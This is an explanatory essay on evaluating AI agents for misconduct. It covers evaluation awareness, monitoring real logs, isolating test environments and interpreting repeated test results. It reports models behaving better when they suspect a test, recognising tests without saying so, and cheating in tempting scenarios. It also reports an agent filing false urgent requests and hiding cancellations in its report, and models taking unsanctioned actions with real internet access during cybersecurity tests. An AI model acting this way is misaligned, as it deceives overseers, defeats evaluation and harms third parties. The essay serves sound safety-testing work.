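Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

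This could make a clean result nearly worthless. In the worst case, an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise does whatever works. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of 300 runs, only 12 would provide any information about how it normally behaves:

300 × 4% = 12 runs

Twelve test runs without misuse are too few to show that an agent rarely misuses a shared system, because its true rate of misuse could still be 22 per cent.

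A model can wonder whether it is in a test, decide that it doesn't matter and act as it would anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked test awareness to a choice the model made, but offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

Researchers can measure whether an agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by telling it so in half of the runs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with a scenario that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. Cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 per cent to 53 per cent. The work took a couple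 of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the drop for Fable 5.2 is real, its good score on a test that it recognises is a poor guide to its everyday behaviour.

A model may notice a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Researchers who discarded every run where the model mentioned a test would therefore keep most of the runs where it suspected one.

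A bad result is harder to dismiss, even if an agent that filed a false urgent request says afterwards that it knew the other customers weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets weren't real and gave invalid reasons for this. A model that can wrongly convince itself that real people are simulated could harm them for the same reason, so the researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

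### Realistic tests and real logs

An agent is less likely to suspect that it's being tested if the scenario is realistic. In the mock dispatch service, the other customers should have ordinary names and dull parcels, and the van should sometimes be late. The impossible deadline should also be mixed in with routine work. If the agent handles 50 deliveries in a morning and only one can't arrive on time, it's less obvious that the temptation is the point of the test. The added realism makes each run longer and more expensive, so the researchers can afford fewer of them. Models may also get better at spotting fake scenarios as fast as researchers improve them.

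Logs from real use avoid the problem because they record what the agent does outside tests, even if it suspects it is being tested. They also cover situations that researchers might not think to invent. Once the print shop's agent is using a real courier, the courier could randomly select 200 of the agent's urgent requests each month and compare them with the customers' orders.

Unlike the mock service, real logs don't show how long everyone would have waited if the agent had been honest. They may also contain customers' private information, and a false request appears in them only after it has made somebody wait longer.

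Searching only some of the logs can miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests to find the three cases of unauthorised access that it disclosed in July 2026, but the search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other sources, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this larger search found the same four cases and no others as severe. It is encouraging that a company can check this many transcripts, although a scan by an AI model can also miss incidents.

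*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents' misbehaviour, makes a case for ordinary monitoring. Some of the agents took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but none effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Routine checks could therefore have caught every incident if anyone had applied them. Such checks may not stay this effective, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to AISI.

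### Keeping tests off live systems

A real courier service would be a bad place to test whether an agent cheats, even though it would be the most realistic one. If the agent filed a false urgent request, real customers would wait longer for their deliveries.

In July 2026, AISI tested the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs across all the models tested. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

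The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21 per cent, is not a reliable estimate for an agent booking a courier. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. The task also called for hacking, although only within the simulated network.

The internet access was deliberate and was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time, but it no longer is. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm and concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

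Telling a model that it is offline isn't enough. In all four of Anthropic's cases, Claude had been told it was offline when it wasn't. Before the first run, someone other than the agent should try to reach the internet from the mock dispatch service and confirm that they can't. The mock service also shouldn't hold passwords or payment details that would work on a real service.

Researchers lose some realism when they simulate an agent's actions, but they can still find serious misconduct. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which every action was simulated. The model misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models, and nobody outside the test was affected.

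### After a failure

Suppose the agent marks the brochures as urgent in 12 of 300 runs. Its developer can train it not to do that and run the test again, but a better score may only mean that the agent has learned not to mislabel brochures. The developer should also test it in new scenarios with different shared systems, such as a clinic's appointment list or a repair queue. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios from their earlier work, but their new search still found other kinds of failure, some of them in Claude models.

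Repeated testing has a statistical trap as well. An agent that misuses the service 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 runs without being caught. If its developer makes ten small changes that don't help and repeats the test after each one, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40 per cent:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = about 0.40

The developer should therefore count the failed attempts and publish them along with the pass. After several failures, it should also require more than 300 clean runs.

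Narrower permissions work even if the training doesn't. The print shop never sends medical supplies, so its agent doesn't need the urgent button. A pharmacy's agent does need it, so a person should approve its urgent requests, as in the earlier example of the late box of gloves. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, also recommends logs that are hard to tamper with.

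Some failures should delay a release. If the agent cancelled other customers' requests and then hid this in its report, the developer couldn't rely on every courier to set the permissions correctly, or on the agent's owner to notice. The company should decide before testing which results would stop a release, because 12 bad runs out of 300 can seem acceptable once a launch date is public and the sales team has made promises.
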